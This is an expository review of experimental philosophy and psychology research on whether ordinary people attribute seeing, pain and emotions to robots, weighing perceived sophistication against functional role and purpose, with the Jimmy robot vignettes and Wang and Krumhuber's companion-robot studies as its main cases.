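# Perceived sophistication and functional role in judgements about whether artificial agents have minds

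## How researchers study what people think about machine minds

Mental state attribution means saying or agreeing that something has a mental state, such as seeing red, knowing about a risk or feeling pain. People attribute mental states to one another and to animals, and some also attribute them to robots and AI systems. These judgements are studied by psychologists and by experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to find out how people apply concepts like pain or knowledge. Researchers often give participants a vignette, a short written case, and ask whether the machine in it sees, knows or feels something. The answers are evidence of how participants think about machines, not of whether any machine has a mind.

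A vignette about a machine usually gives readers some idea of how advanced the machine is, as well as what happens inside it and what it does as a result. Either kind of information could affect their answers, and a small robot from a much-discussed 2010 experiment illustrates how hard it is to tell which one did.

### Jimmy and Timmy

Sytsma and Machery (2010), in *Two conceptions of subjective experience*, asked whether ordinary people classify mental states the way philosophers do. Philosophers usually class both seeing red and feeling pain as phenomenal states, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them. Intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, are about something. The two classes overlap, since a desire can also have a feel. Philosophers often add that the phenomenal character of seeing and feeling pain is obvious to anyone who has had these experiences. If so,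 people with no philosophical training should treat seeing red and feeling pain alike when they decide whether a robot can have them.

Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* gives a lightly revised version of the seeing vignette, in which the target is a blue box instead of a red one. The robot, Jimmy, is "a relatively simple robot built at a state university", with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Experimenters put Jimmy in a room with three boxes that differ only in colour and tell it to move the box of one colour in front of the door. Jimmy does this correctly and without noticeable difficulty, then does it again on three consecutive days with the boxes in a new order. Other participants read the same story about Timmy, "a normal undergraduate at a state university". The pain vignettes involve an electric shock, which the robot and the undergraduate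 avoid in the same way.

Each participant read about one agent and answered one question on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Sytsma and Machery analysed 603 responses from an online survey, after excluding people who gave too little information about themselves or misread the case. For example, a few participants took "see red" to mean "is angry", and a few thought someone was steering the robot by remote control. The philosophers in the sample were pursuing or had completed an undergraduate major in philosophy, or had some graduate training in it.

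| Question | No philosophical training | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Did Timmy see red? | 5.98 | 5.90 |
| Did Timmy feel pain? | 6.15 | 6.44 |
| Did Jimmy see red? | 5.15 | 3.48 |
| Did Jimmy feel pain? | 2.54 | 2.02 |

Philosophers tended to deny that Jimmy saw red and that Jimmy felt pain. People without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but deny that Jimmy felt pain. Their average answers to the two questions differed by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale, which is more than the standard deviation of either. But those standard deviations were nearly 2, so a fair number of participants must have gone against the average.

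Snap answers don't fully explain the seeing result. Sytsma describes three follow-up studies that he ran with Machery. In one, participants also took a short test of how readily people override a tempting first response, and their scores did not correlate with their answers about Jimmy. In another, they took the test first, to put them in a reflective mood. In the third, they read the vignette from a very poor printout, which slows people down. Most still answered that Jimmy saw the colour, including most of those who got at least one test question right when the test came first. What they meant by "saw" is disputed. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, later extended the experiment across cultures and took the results as further evidence that the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread.

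### Smells and the pleasantness hypothesis

Sytsma and Machery proposed that people sort mental states by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has it, rather than by whether there is something it is like to be in that state. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing red is normally neither pleasant nor unpleasant. On this hypothesis, people will accept that a simple robot perceives things but resist the idea that it can enjoy or suffer anything.

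Smell is a good test because smelling is a kind of perception, yet many smells are pleasant or unpleasant. In their second study, limited to people without philosophical training, the robot Jimmy's mean rating for feeling anger was 3.06, a denial similar to the one for pain. His mean for smelling banana was 3.89, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Timmy scored about 5.8 on both. So participants did not readily attribute every kind of perception to the robot.

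The third study asked 177 students about three smells: banana, vomit and isoamyl acetate, a compound that smells of banana but whose name means nothing to most people. Jimmy scored 4.11 for banana, 4.15 for vomit and 5.31 for isoamyl acetate, which was significantly higher than for either familiar smell. The proposed explanation is that participants who didn't know whether isoamyl acetate is pleasant had no particular pleasure or disgust to deny the robot, so they answered much as they had about red.

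This fits the hypothesis only loosely. Vomit is about as unpleasant as smells get, so the hypothesis would suggest a clear no, but participants were undecided. The overall analysis also found a difference between robot and undergraduate but no interaction between agent and smell, so the data do not establish that the choice of smell mattered more for Jimmy than for Timmy. Sytsma (2013), in *Revisiting the Valence Account*, later presented new evidence against the hypothesis and suggested instead that people think of both colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. Other researchers challenged the hypothesis with vignettes that give the robot richer functions.

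### Agency and experience

The best-known attempt to map how people organise mental life as a whole is *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). They presented 13 characters, among them a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked respondents to compare every possible pair of characters on a single capacity, such as feeling pain. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys covering 18 capacities and six personal judgements. They analysed how the ratings of the capacities rose and fell together, and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience, the capacity to feel and sense, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, and explained 88% of the variance. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and three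 others. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents saw the infant as high in experience and low in agency, God as having agency without experience, and normal adults as highest in both. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, in reviewing the work on robots, notes that Kismet rated below adult humans on both dimensions, with a larger gap for experience. The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience (0.85).

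Experience and agency are only roughly ordinary people's versions of phenomenal and intentional states. In Gray and colleagues' supplementary table, "consciousness" loaded almost equally on both dimensions, at 0.71 and 0.69. Reuter also points out in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that their survey didn't ask about seeing colours, a phenomenal state that people were willing to attribute to the robot Jimmy.

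Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, did ask about seeing. They reproduced agency and experience with the original method, but objected that comparing characters on one capacity at a time shows how people rank beings, which may differ from how they divide up mental life. So they had each participant judge a single being, at first either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, which they named body, heart and mind. Pain was clearly in the body group with hunger and tiredness, while seeing was in the mind group with remembering things and recognising people. The participants who judged Jimmy had also separated seeing from pain, and the match makes it less likely that their answers were peculiar to one story about boxes.

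Researchers still use the original 18 capacities. In the first experiment of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ratings of a robot on 17 of them fell into three factors, and the researchers then forced the analysis to yield two. Agency and experience conveniently summarise answers about machines, but a single experience score can combine capacities that people treat quite differently.

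### Two explanations for one answer

None of this explains why people denied that Jimmy felt pain. The vignette's first sentence presents Jimmy as relatively simple, which probably lowers the robot's perceived sophistication, meaning how advanced or complex people think a machine is, whatever it can actually do. The rest describes Jimmy's equipment and behaviour, from which readers can draw conclusions about functional role. The functional role of a state is what causes it, what behaviour it causes and how it affects other states. Pain typically comes from damage and makes the sufferer pull away. It also produces distress, a wish for it to stop and a memory that makes the next encounter with its cause unpleasant. The vignette gives Jimmy the outward part of this role, through the shock and the avoidance, but readers have to imagine most of the inward part. Someone who answers "clearly no"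 may think that such a simple machine could not feel pain, or that nothing inside Jimmy does what pain does in a person.

A confound is a second difference between two conditions of an experiment that could explain the result. Sytsma and Machery, who designed the Jimmy study, knew the problem well because they had found it in work by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz. Knobe and Prinz had reported in 2008 that people find it natural to say that a corporation intends something but odd to say that it feels something. They concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to corporations. In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009), Sytsma and Machery replied that corporations also behave differently from people. On a scale from 1 ("clearly weird") to 7 ("clearly natural"), their participants gave 6.5 to "Acme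 Corporation intends to release a new product this January" and 1.6 to "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain". But they gave only 1.2 to "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce", which people can find odd without having a concept of consciousness. People may therefore find it odd to say that a corporation is in pain because it can't wince or otherwise behave as someone in pain does.

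Sytsma and Machery used a simple robot to get around this problem. It is an individual and can carry out the same task as a human, but it is different enough from a human that people hesitate to attribute feelings to it, as they might not with an android from *Star Trek*. In their 2010 paper they argued that since Jimmy and Timmy behave identically, a difference in answers could not plausibly come from function or behaviour. A year earlier they had been more cautious, conceding that readers might still assume that the human can do things the robot cannot. That concession seems right, because "a normal undergraduate" suggests a lifetime of abilities that the story never mentions, while "a relatively simple robot" does not. The two descriptions also differ in how advanced the agent sounds and in what it is made of, so comparing Jimmy with Timmy cannot show which difference affected people's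 answers.

Jimmy was just as simple a robot in the story about seeing as in the story about pain, yet people accepted that it saw red. A low opinion of a machine therefore does not lead people to deny it every mental state. It could still explain why people denied that Jimmy felt pain, if they think that feeling pain takes a more advanced machine than seeing colour does. Functional role could also explain the difference, since moving the right box is a large part of what seeing a colour enables anyone to do, while avoiding a shock is perhaps a smaller part of what pain does.

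The same problem arises with Kismet, except that it sounds both advanced and functionally rich. Gray and colleagues described it to their respondents as "part of a new class of 'sociable' robots" and said that it picks up social signals from sound and sight and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Because Kismet was the only robot in the survey, the researchers could not separate the effects of sophistication and functional role.

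### The possible answers

Attribution functionalism is the view that people decide which mental states to attribute from functional information alone. If this view is right, people's answers about pain should stay the same when only the opening of the vignette is changed, to describe Jimmy as one of the most advanced robots in the world. This assumes that the change doesn't lead them to new conclusions about what Jimmy's states do. Their answers should change only when the robot acquires a state that does more of what pain does.

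Sophistication might matter instead. People may loosely associate feelings with complicated things without considering what a particular state does. If so, the new opening would raise agreement that Jimmy feels pain, and a long account of Jimmy's inner workings would raise it only by making the robot sound more sophisticated. Both cues might also matter separately, each changing people's answers while the other stays fixed.

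Sophistication may also matter only as a clue to functional role, which is harder to test. Readers who learn that a robot is highly advanced will probably assume that it monitors damage, remembers what caused it and changes its plans accordingly, even if the vignette mentions none of this. An experimenter who changed the opening could then easily mistake the effect of these assumed functions for an effect of the word "advanced". Researchers can check by spelling out the functions in both the simple and the advanced version and seeing whether the effect of the opening disappears. Readers can also infer sophistication from functions, because a machine with a long list of functions sounds advanced whether or not anyone calls it so.

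Perhaps neither cue explains the Jimmy result. On the embodiment view, people attribute phenomenal states only to things with the right kind of body, so they would deny that a robot with a camera and wheels like Jimmy's feels pain, whatever its functions. Reuter finds some consensus that physical make-up is a central factor in attributions of conscious states, though he also cites a dissenting study. To explain why people still say Jimmy sees red, the view's defenders must add that people do not treat seeing red, at least in a robot, as a phenomenal state.

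People may not judge every mental state in the same way. They might go by a robot's function when deciding whether it sees, but by its body when deciding whether it feels pain. If so, an experiment that asked about only one of these states would mislead us about the other.

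## Functional role and purpose

A robot's purpose is the job its makers built it for, such as keeping lonely people company or welding car doors. People sometimes call this its function, but it differs from the functional role of the robot's states, which consists of what causes those states and what they cause. A welding robot might have a state that is caused by damage, interrupts its work and makes it avoid whatever did the damage, even though it wasn't built for companionship. A companion robot that only plays recorded greetings might have no such state. People who read a short description of a robot usually learn about either its purpose or its inner states and have to guess at the other.

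Philosophers have worked out in some detail how functional role could determine which mental states something has. A few have used Jimmy, the simple robot that moves boxes, to test whether ordinary people think this way. Psychologists have tested the effect of purpose by comparing companion robots with commercial ones.

### Defining pain by what it does

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists hold that something is a mental state of a particular type because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not because of its internal constitution. Similarly, anything that does the job of catching mice is a mousetrap, whether it is made of wood or plastic. Analytic functionalists also hold that ordinary words like "pain" already have functional definitions, which competent speakers tacitly grasp. This second claim could be false even if functionalism is true.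 Water is H2O, but people talked about water for centuries without meaning anything about hydrogen. Pain might likewise turn out to be a functional state without anyone having meant that by the word.

The philosopher David Lewis explained how to write such a definition in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He started from platitudes, the things about a mental state that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. A short list for pain might be:

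- Damage to the body usually causes pain.
- Pain makes people wince and pull away from whatever is hurting them.
- Pain causes distress, and distress makes people groan or cry.
- Pain causes a desire for it to stop, and this desire makes people do things that have ended pain before.

As a definition, the list looks circular. Distress and desire are mental states too, and a list of platitudes about distress would mention pain. Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the mental terms together, using a technique that he adapted from the mathematician Frank Ramsey. The platitudes are joined into one long sentence, and a variable replaces each mental term wherever it occurs. Ordinary words like "damage" and "wince" stay. With *x* for pain, *y* for distress and *z* for the desire that it stop, the sentence becomes:

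> There are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that damage to the body usually causes *x*; *x* causes wincing and pulling away; *x* causes *y* and *z*; *y* causes groaning or crying; and *z* causes actions that have ended *x* before.

If we write T for this pattern of causes and effects, the sentence has the form ∃*x*∃*y*∃*z* T(*x*, *y*, *z*). Pain, distress and the desire are then the first, second and third states in the only trio that fits T. Since T contains no mental words, someone could in principle check whether a creature has states that fit it without already knowing what pain is.

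Lewis compared this to a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to commit the murder, and describes what each of them did without saying who they are. If exactly three people did those things, they are X, Y and Z, and investigators can find out who they are. In the same way, the platitudes specify pain by its causes and effects, and scientists can find out which state has them. In people it is presumably some state of the brain.

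A realistic list would be much longer and would also mention beliefs, attention and memory. Some of the platitudes might be false, so Lewis allowed a state to qualify if it fits most of them. This makes the definition more plausible but also vaguer, because it doesn't specify how much of the role of pain a robot's state would have to play to count as pain.

The story of Jimmy and the electric shock describes only the outward causes and effects of *x*. A reader who tacitly used Lewis's definition would have to decide whether Jimmy also has states that fit *y* and *z*, and would have little reason to think so.

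### Thought experiments and surveys

Philosophers originally argued about these definitions with thought experiments. Ned Block imagined the people of China communicating by radio to reproduce the functional organisation of a human brain and control an artificial body. Many philosophers find it absurd that the nation as a whole would then feel pain, even though it would have states with the right causes and effects. John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. The answers are perfect, but the person doesn't understand them. If our concepts of pain and understanding were purely functional, pain and understanding should not seem to be missing in these cases.

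Mark Phelan, a philosopher at Lawrence University, argued for a different approach in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* on The Brains Blog. He observed that such examples took up much of late twentieth-century philosophy of mind without producing a very definite conclusion. He also cited Lewis's remark that analytic functionalism can in principle be tested like any other hypothesis about what words conventionally mean. If so, we can ask people who have no stake in the dispute.

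Simpler cases, such as a robot that smells something, are also preferable because they are easier to imagine. Block's nation and Searle's room are so strange that people may find it hard to keep the stipulated functions in mind, and may react instead to the picture of a crowd or a man with a rule book.

### Giving a robot a reason to smell

In *Function and Feeling Machines* (2013), Wesley Buckwalter and Phelan used the case of Jimmy to challenge the pleasantness hypothesis. Sytsma and Machery had based that hypothesis partly on the finding that people were more willing to say that Jimmy smelled isoamyl acetate than banana or vomit.

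Participants' assumptions about Jimmy's function might explain the same answers. Isoamyl acetate sounds like something a university laboratory might want a robot to detect, but it is harder to see why anyone would build a box-moving robot to smell vomit, or what it would do about the smell. If so, participants were responding to what they assumed Jimmy could do, and would have answered differently if the story had given the smell a use.

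To decide between the explanations, an experimenter has to vary the functional information and the pleasantness of the state separately. If attributions depend on pleasantness, people should resist attributing the experience of a foul smell or a feeling of anger to the robot whatever its functions. If they depend on functional information, people should become more willing to attribute the state once the robot has a use for it, and its pleasantness should matter little. Buckwalter and Phelan ran two experiments, on smells and felt emotions, and reported that participants' answers about a simple robot depended on functional assumptions and not on whether the states were pleasant or unpleasant.

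This counts against both the pleasantness hypothesis, which already had problems, and the idea that people refuse to attribute phenomenal states to anything mechanical. According to The Brains Blog, people are "perfectly willing" to attribute such states to robots when the description leads them to make the right functional assumptions.

The result is less informative about functional role in Lewis's sense. Buckwalter and Phelan interpreted the answers as responses to functional assumptions about the robot, but such assumptions can concern its job as well as its internal states. Suppose readers learn that a robot can smell gas so that it can warn people about leaks. From this purpose they can work out that gas causes the smelling and the smelling causes a warning, which is part of its functional role. But the purpose might also make the word "smell" seem natural without readers thinking about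 what happens inside the robot. The findings for smell and emotion also may not extend to Jimmy's electric shock, since that story already includes damage and avoidance, and people still deny that the robot feels pain.

### Ghosts, companies and copies

*Phenomenal Consciousness Disembodied* (Buckwalter and Phelan, 2014) tested the embodiment view, on which only things with the right kind of body count as having phenomenal states, by comparing a ghost with a living human. According to The Brains Blog, people were no less willing to attribute happiness and anger to the ghost than to the human, provided that the ghost's states filled the appropriate causal roles. People would apparently attribute anger, for example, to a ghost who is angry because someone has wronged him and who acts on that anger.

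If people thought feelings required a living body, they should have been much less willing to attribute them to the ghost. But a ghost is normally the ghost of a person, so readers may assume it can still feel the happiness and anger that the person could. Stories and films also give ghosts faces, voices and grudges. None of this applies to a robot, which has no human past. Happiness and anger may also be the easiest feelings to imagine without a body, since their usual causes are events and other people's actions. Asking whether a ghost can also have bodily sensations, such as a toothache, would help test this explanation.

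Phelan and Buckwalter's *Analytic Functionalism and Mental State Attribution* (2012) presents new experiments and reviews earlier ones on robots, cyborgs, corporations and God. The argument is an inference to the best explanation. Phelan and Buckwalter found a lack of control for function in many of the experiments that had appeared to show that people don't attribute feelings to things without a biological body. God, for example, has no body, but also cannot be injured or go short of food, so the usual causes of pain and hunger are missing too.

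Corporations illustrate both the argument and its difficulties. In the survey by Knobe and Prinz, which Reuter reviews, people found it natural to say that Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision, with a mean of 6.1 out of 7, but not that it "feels regret", which scored 2.8. The second sentence adds the idea of feeling, but it also leaves out what the regret is about. Adam Arico varied the two things separately in 2010 and found that adding "feeling" had no effect on how natural the sentences sounded, while adding a context such as "about the court's ruling" had a substantial effect. A functionalist can say that the context supplies a cause for the state, but it may just make the sentence more complete. In 2013, Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols questioned whether people who talk this way attribute anything to the company itself. Participants asked to replace the company's name with a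 pronoun were more likely to choose a plural one for mental states, which suggests that they had the company's members in mind.

The general complaint about earlier experiments is fair, and Sytsma and Machery had made a similar one in 2009, when they asked for comparisons between entities with functionally equivalent descriptions. But the complaint is easy to make after the fact. Any two things with different bodies will probably differ in what readers assume they can do, so a functionalist can always suggest that some unmentioned function explains the result. Researchers can test that suggestion only by finding out what participants assumed. Phelan returned to the problem in *Attribution functionalism* (2026), which, according to PhilPeople's *Mark Phelan* page, found unbalanced functional inferences in the main experiments on embodiment.

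Perfect copies present a different problem, because by stipulation they should have the same functions as the original. Reuter describes a study by Sytsma and Snater (2021) in which people imagined that scientists had scanned them and made an exact physical duplicate, including the brain. The statement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured received a mean rating of only 4.25 on a seven-point agreement scale. Since the duplicate would also have the same body, attribution functionalism and the embodiment view both predict firmer agreement than this.

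People may think feelings depend on something that scientists could not copy, such as a soul, or they may have doubted that the copy would work. Reuter points out that the study did not ask about physical attributes, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) did ask about them, in a study where participants read about a hamster and a 100% identical duplicate. The researchers excluded anyone who gave the duplicate lower ratings for physical attributes such as having a scar. The remaining participants still rated the duplicate's mental attributes 1.15 points lower on average than the original's, although the duplicate's mean rating stayed above the scale's midpoint.

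The mental attributes included being afraid of Mike, an intern at the laboratory. A functionalist can explain why someone would doubt that the duplicate hamster has this fear, since part of the fear's role is that unpleasant encounters with Mike caused it, and the duplicate has never met him. This explanation doesn't work for pain, which doesn't require any past experience. Someone who accepts that the duplicate has working nerves and a working brain, but doubts that it would feel an injury, is not relying on functional information alone.

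### Clues to pain or the meaning of "pain"

People could rely heavily on functional information without thinking that a mental state is only a functional role. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash does not think that measles is a rash, and people who take wincing and groaning as signs of pain may likewise think that pain is something other than this behaviour.

Eric Thomson raised this objection in the comments on The Brains Blog, using the example of a grandmother whose stomach hurts. She knows she is in pain because she feels it, not because she notices that one of her states has the right causes and effects, and how it feels seems to be what she means by "pain". Someone can also feel pain in an arm amputated years ago. Thomson suggested that people may have two sufficient conditions for attributing pain, one functional and one experiential. If so, analytic functionalists would have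 to show that people equate the two.

Thomson also proposed testing this by telling people that someone's experience of a red sunset now makes that person jump about and clutch their toe, then asking whether it has become an experience of pain in the toe. He expected people to say that it had not, whatever the experience caused.

Phelan replied that he would expect the same answer. He proposes that people think of pain as physical damage, not as a mental state, and of the experience of pain as a mental state that represents the damage. Similarly, an experience of red represents something outside the mind as red. An experience that represents a sunset does not come to represent an injured toe just because it makes someone jump. People can use this theory without being able to state it.

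Some survey results fit the first part of the proposal. Reuter reports an experiment about soldiers who are seriously injured in battle but say they feel no pain until the fighting is over. Given two options, 70.2% of participants chose the one saying that such a soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it, and the rest chose the one saying that he has no pain. In another study, 65% accepted that a woman who felt a pain in her ankle after taking an antidepressant might only have hallucinated it. Both answers make sense if pain is something in the body that a person can fail to notice or mistakenly seem to feel. Other researchers found that people's answers about pain depend strongly on context, so people may not have a single view of it.

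Sytsma starts from much the same idea but uses it to explain the original results about Jimmy. If people think of colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind, they will agree that there is red in the room for Jimmy to see, but not that there is any pain in the robot's metal body for it to feel. On this account, Jimmy lacks the object of the experience, while a functionalist would say that the robot lacks the inner states that respond to it. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a robot that monitors its own damage in detail and reacts to it in elaborate ways. On Sytsma's account, people would have no more reason to attribute pain to this robot than to Jimmy, unless they came to think that the damage itself is a pain.

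Phelan's reply deals with the sunset example but weakens the theory. When Thomson asked whether representation was itself a functional matter, Phelan said he did not want to explain it in purely functional terms and was inclined towards externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on things outside the mind. The theory therefore no longer explains mental states solely by causes and effects within the system. The reply also leaves the objection about evidence unanswered. In a typical experiment, participants who read more about a robot's functions agree more strongly that it has some mental state. People would respond this way whether they defined the state by its functions or used the functions only as clues to it.

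We don't need to settle this, however, to find out which parts of a description change people's answers. Attribution functionalism is a claim about the information people use, and it could be true even if everyone agreed with Thomson's grandmother about what pain is.

### More functions or a more advanced machine

Extra functions can confound a functionalist experiment because they also make a robot sound more advanced. If participants become more willing to say that a robot smells gas once they know that it warns people about leaks, the function itself may have persuaded them, or they may just think the robot is more advanced.

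Buckwalter and Phelan described their robot as simple, which helps a little to separate the effect of its functional role from that of its perceived sophistication. But readers can still be impressed by what the robot does, and may even conclude that its builders are understating how sophisticated it is.

A better control would be a robot with an equally impressive function that has nothing to do with the state in question. Some participants could read about a robot that uses smells to find gas leaks, and others about one that uses sound to find faults in engines. If functions matter because of the roles they give to particular states, ratings of the ability to smell should rise much only for the first robot, but they should rise for both if functions matter because they make a robot sound advanced. Researchers could also ask participants how advanced each robot seemed and check that the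 ratings matched.

Asking about more than one kind of mental state helps even when participants don't rate a robot's sophistication. Information that improves people's general opinion of the robot should affect many of their answers, perhaps especially those about thinking, which people readily associate with advanced machines. Information that affects only their answers about feelings probably works in some other way.

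### Companions and salespeople

Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, asked about both thinking and feeling. They used "function" to mean a robot's purpose. A social purpose was to provide support and companionship, and an economic purpose was to bring companies profits and other financial benefits. They expected people to attribute more emotion to robots with a social purpose, and to assume a robot's purpose was economic when its description didn't mention one.

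The first study had 151 participants, recruited in libraries and cafés in central London. Each participant read about four robots. The basic profiles described technical abilities, such as learning movements from a demonstrator and adjusting them to the situation. One group read only these profiles. For a second group, each profile ended with a commercial job, such as a salesperson who guides customers to products and answers their questions. For a third, it ended with a social job, such as a caregiver who keeps lonely people company, reminds them of daily activities and talks with them.

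Participants then rated the robots from 0 to 100. The emotion score combined the capacities to experience emotions, have feelings and be emotional. The cognition score combined self-control, analytical thinking and rationality. Robots with a social job scored significantly higher on emotion than robots with an economic job (by 12.4 points) and robots with no stated job (by 14.3 points). The cognition scores did not differ significantly.

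The jobs in this study, however, came with activities such as keeping someone company and reminding them of their day, so the descriptions differed in stated functions as well as purpose. Wang and Krumhuber's second study used the same profiles but replaced the jobs with a prediction, attributed to a recent analysis, that the robot would be of "profound" social or economic value, followed by a definition of that value. Fifty people each rated a robot with no stated value, then a social and an economic one in varying order. The social robot again scored higher on emotion, by 10.2 points over the economic robot and 8.5 over the one with no stated value.

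The third study dropped the profiles of abilities. Its 172 online participants saw pictures of three robots with neutral expressions, cropped to the head and shoulders. One picture had no text, one had a statement that the robot was of high value, and one had a statement that it was of low value. Half of the participants read about social value and half about economic value, and the researchers rotated the pictures so that no face always went with the same description.

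| Study and description | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: social | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Jobs: economic | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| Jobs: none stated | 11.6 | 64.6 |
| Predicted value: social | 27.3 | 57.2 |
| Predicted value: economic | 17.1 | 58.0 |
| Predicted value: none stated | 18.8 | 56.0 |
| Pictures: high social value | 36.9 | 60.0 |
| Pictures: low social value | 26.9 | 60.1 |
| Pictures: no text, social group | 24.7 | 57.2 |
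| Pictures: high economic value | 24.1 | 59.1 |
| Pictures: low economic value | 23.0 | 51.3 |
| Pictures: no text, economic group | 21.9 | 60.1 |

The effect on emotion appeared with three different ways of conveying purpose. In the first study, no participant saw both kinds of robot, so the effect can't be explained by people noticing the contrast and guessing what the researchers wanted. The effect was modest. A social purpose made participants less dismissive of the idea that a robot has feelings but generally didn't persuade them. Even the robots with high social value averaged well below 50 on emotion, while nearly every robot scored above 55 on cognition.

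Perceived sophistication does not explain this pattern well. If companion robots had seemed more advanced in general, participants should have rated them higher on cognition too, and the scale left room for higher ratings. But the social and economic robots' cognition scores were within a point of each other in the first two studies, as were those of the high-value robots in the third. Participants might still have seen companion robots as emotionally advanced, but that is close to saying that they inferred particular abilities.

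Low economic value showed the opposite pattern, reducing cognition scores by about eight points compared with high economic value and leaving emotion scores almost unchanged. A robot that experts expect to have little commercial use may well sound unsophisticated, so the drop could be an effect of perceived sophistication on judgements about thinking. Emotion scores had less room to fall because they were already in the low twenties. Low social value did not reduce cognition scores, perhaps because people don't expect an intelligent industrial robot to be a good companion.

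### Which robot to save

Wang and Krumhuber's last study was closer to the question about Jimmy and the shock. They asked 110 people to imagine that an electromagnetic wave was about to strike a laboratory with four robots in it. The robots had high or low social or economic value, and a shielded room could protect only three of them. Participants rated from 0 to 7 how willing they would be to sacrifice each robot to save the others, and how much pain and sadness it would feel from the shock. The researchers combined the pain and sadness ratings into one emotion score.

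The robot with high social value averaged 3.62 on emotion, against 2.29 to 2.43 for the other three. Participants were also least willing to sacrifice it, with a score of 2.95, compared with 3.60 for the robot with high economic value and about 5.5 for the two low-value robots. Robots with higher emotion scores tended to have lower sacrifice scores, with a correlation of −0.33.

A robot's purpose can therefore change what people say about its response to a shock, even when they learn nothing new about its machinery. The score combined pain with sadness, so we can't tell how much of the change concerned pain. A companion robot seems more likely to be sad than a factory robot, but there is no obvious reason for it to be more sensitive to electricity.

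Participants' willingness to protect a robot evidently came mostly from its usefulness. They spared the robot with high economic value as well as the one with high social value, though they thought the economically valuable robot felt no more than the two they were ready to sacrifice. Wang and Krumhuber take the moral result as a sign that high social value gives robots a claim to protection, because people see them as able to feel. Attributed feelings might explain only the 0.65-point difference between the two useful robots, and the correlation doesn't establish that they do, since a social purpose could raise both scores independently. Wang and Krumhuber also calculated the correlation as if the four ratings from each of the 110 participants were 440 separate observations, which makes it look more certain than it is.

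### How a purpose suggests feelings

An artificial agent's purpose may affect people's judgements about its mind by association. Wang and Krumhuber draw on social role theory, which holds that people infer someone's traits from their role. People tend to see businesspeople as more capable thinkers but less emotional than housewives and artists, and they see charities as warmer but less competent than companies. If people extend this habit to machines, a robot that looks after the lonely will seem warm because caregivers do. People could form that impression without considering what states the robot has or what those states do.

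Purpose may instead affect judgements through the functions that participants infer from it. To keep someone company, a robot presumably has to notice when that person is unhappy, respond suitably and remember what helped last time. Participants who inferred these abilities might then attribute feelings to the robot because of them. The results for low social value fit this account fairly well. A robot that experts expect to be bad at companionship needs none of these abilities, and its emotion score did not differ significantly from that of a robot with no description. But the results also fit the association account, because a machine of low social value doesn't sound like a caregiver.

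The experiments cannot show which of these accounts is correct, because the researchers never asked participants what they thought the robots could do. In a pilot test, 56 other people rated the social jobs as conveying more social value than the economic ones, with averages of 59.5 and 29.3. This shows that participants would have understood the robots' purpose, but not what abilities they inferred from it.

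The functional account also has a gap, because recognising someone's sadness is different from being sad. On a definition like Lewis's, sadness is a state that results from losses and disappointments, saps energy, and makes other things seem less worth doing. A robot could detect sadness in a human voice and reply kindly without being in any such state. If participants inferred "it has feelings" from "it can tell how people feel", they were not applying the functional definition of an emotion very carefully. They may have been responding to an emotional display, real or imagined. Wang and Krumhuber cite an earlier experiment by Friederike Eyssel and colleagues (2010), in which people saw a robot as more humanlike when it could express emotions.

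An experimenter could separate purpose from these functions by pairing them in unusual ways. One robot might work in a warehouse, recognise stress in its colleagues' voices and change its behaviour to calm them. Another might be a companion that reads aloud and plays music on request but cannot recognise or express emotions. If purpose matters only because of the functions it suggests, participants should attribute more feeling to the warehouse robot. If they still attributed more to the companion, its purpose would be influencing their judgements directly. Another version of the warehouse robot could also have setbacks that slow its work and change its priorities. Comparing the two versions would show whether people care about a state that plays the role of sadness or only about skill in dealing with sad people.

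## Prestige, stated complexity and added capacities

A psychologist who wanted the robot Jimmy to sound more advanced could use a prestige cue, such as naming one of the world's leading robotics laboratories as its builder instead of a state university. The psychologist could also say that Jimmy runs an extremely complex program, or give it more capacities, such as a memory for faces or an understanding of what people want.

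Only the added capacities explicitly change what Jimmy can do, although readers may also expect a robot with a famous builder or a complex program to be able to do more.

### A famous builder

If a famous builder is only a clue to what a robot can do, the builder's name should matter less once the story describes the robot's functions. But a good reputation also makes claims easier to believe. Readers may doubt that a robot from a student workshop can recognise grief, but accept the same claim about a robot from a famous laboratory. In that case the builder's name should matter most when the story lists impressive capacities, because readers have more to believe or doubt. An experimenter who varied both the builder and the list of capacities could therefore find that the list weakens or strengthens the builder's effect, and attribution functionalism could explain either result. An effect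 that stayed the same whatever the list contained would be better evidence that prestige matters in itself, although the two tendencies might also cancel out. To check, the experimenter would have to ask participants which capacities they thought the robot had.

Readers can also infer a robot's purpose from who built it. They would expect very different robots from a toy company and a weapons manufacturer, even if the two were equally prestigious. Wang and Krumhuber found that people attribute more emotion to companion robots than to commercial ones, so a fair test of prestige would compare two builders in the same line of business.

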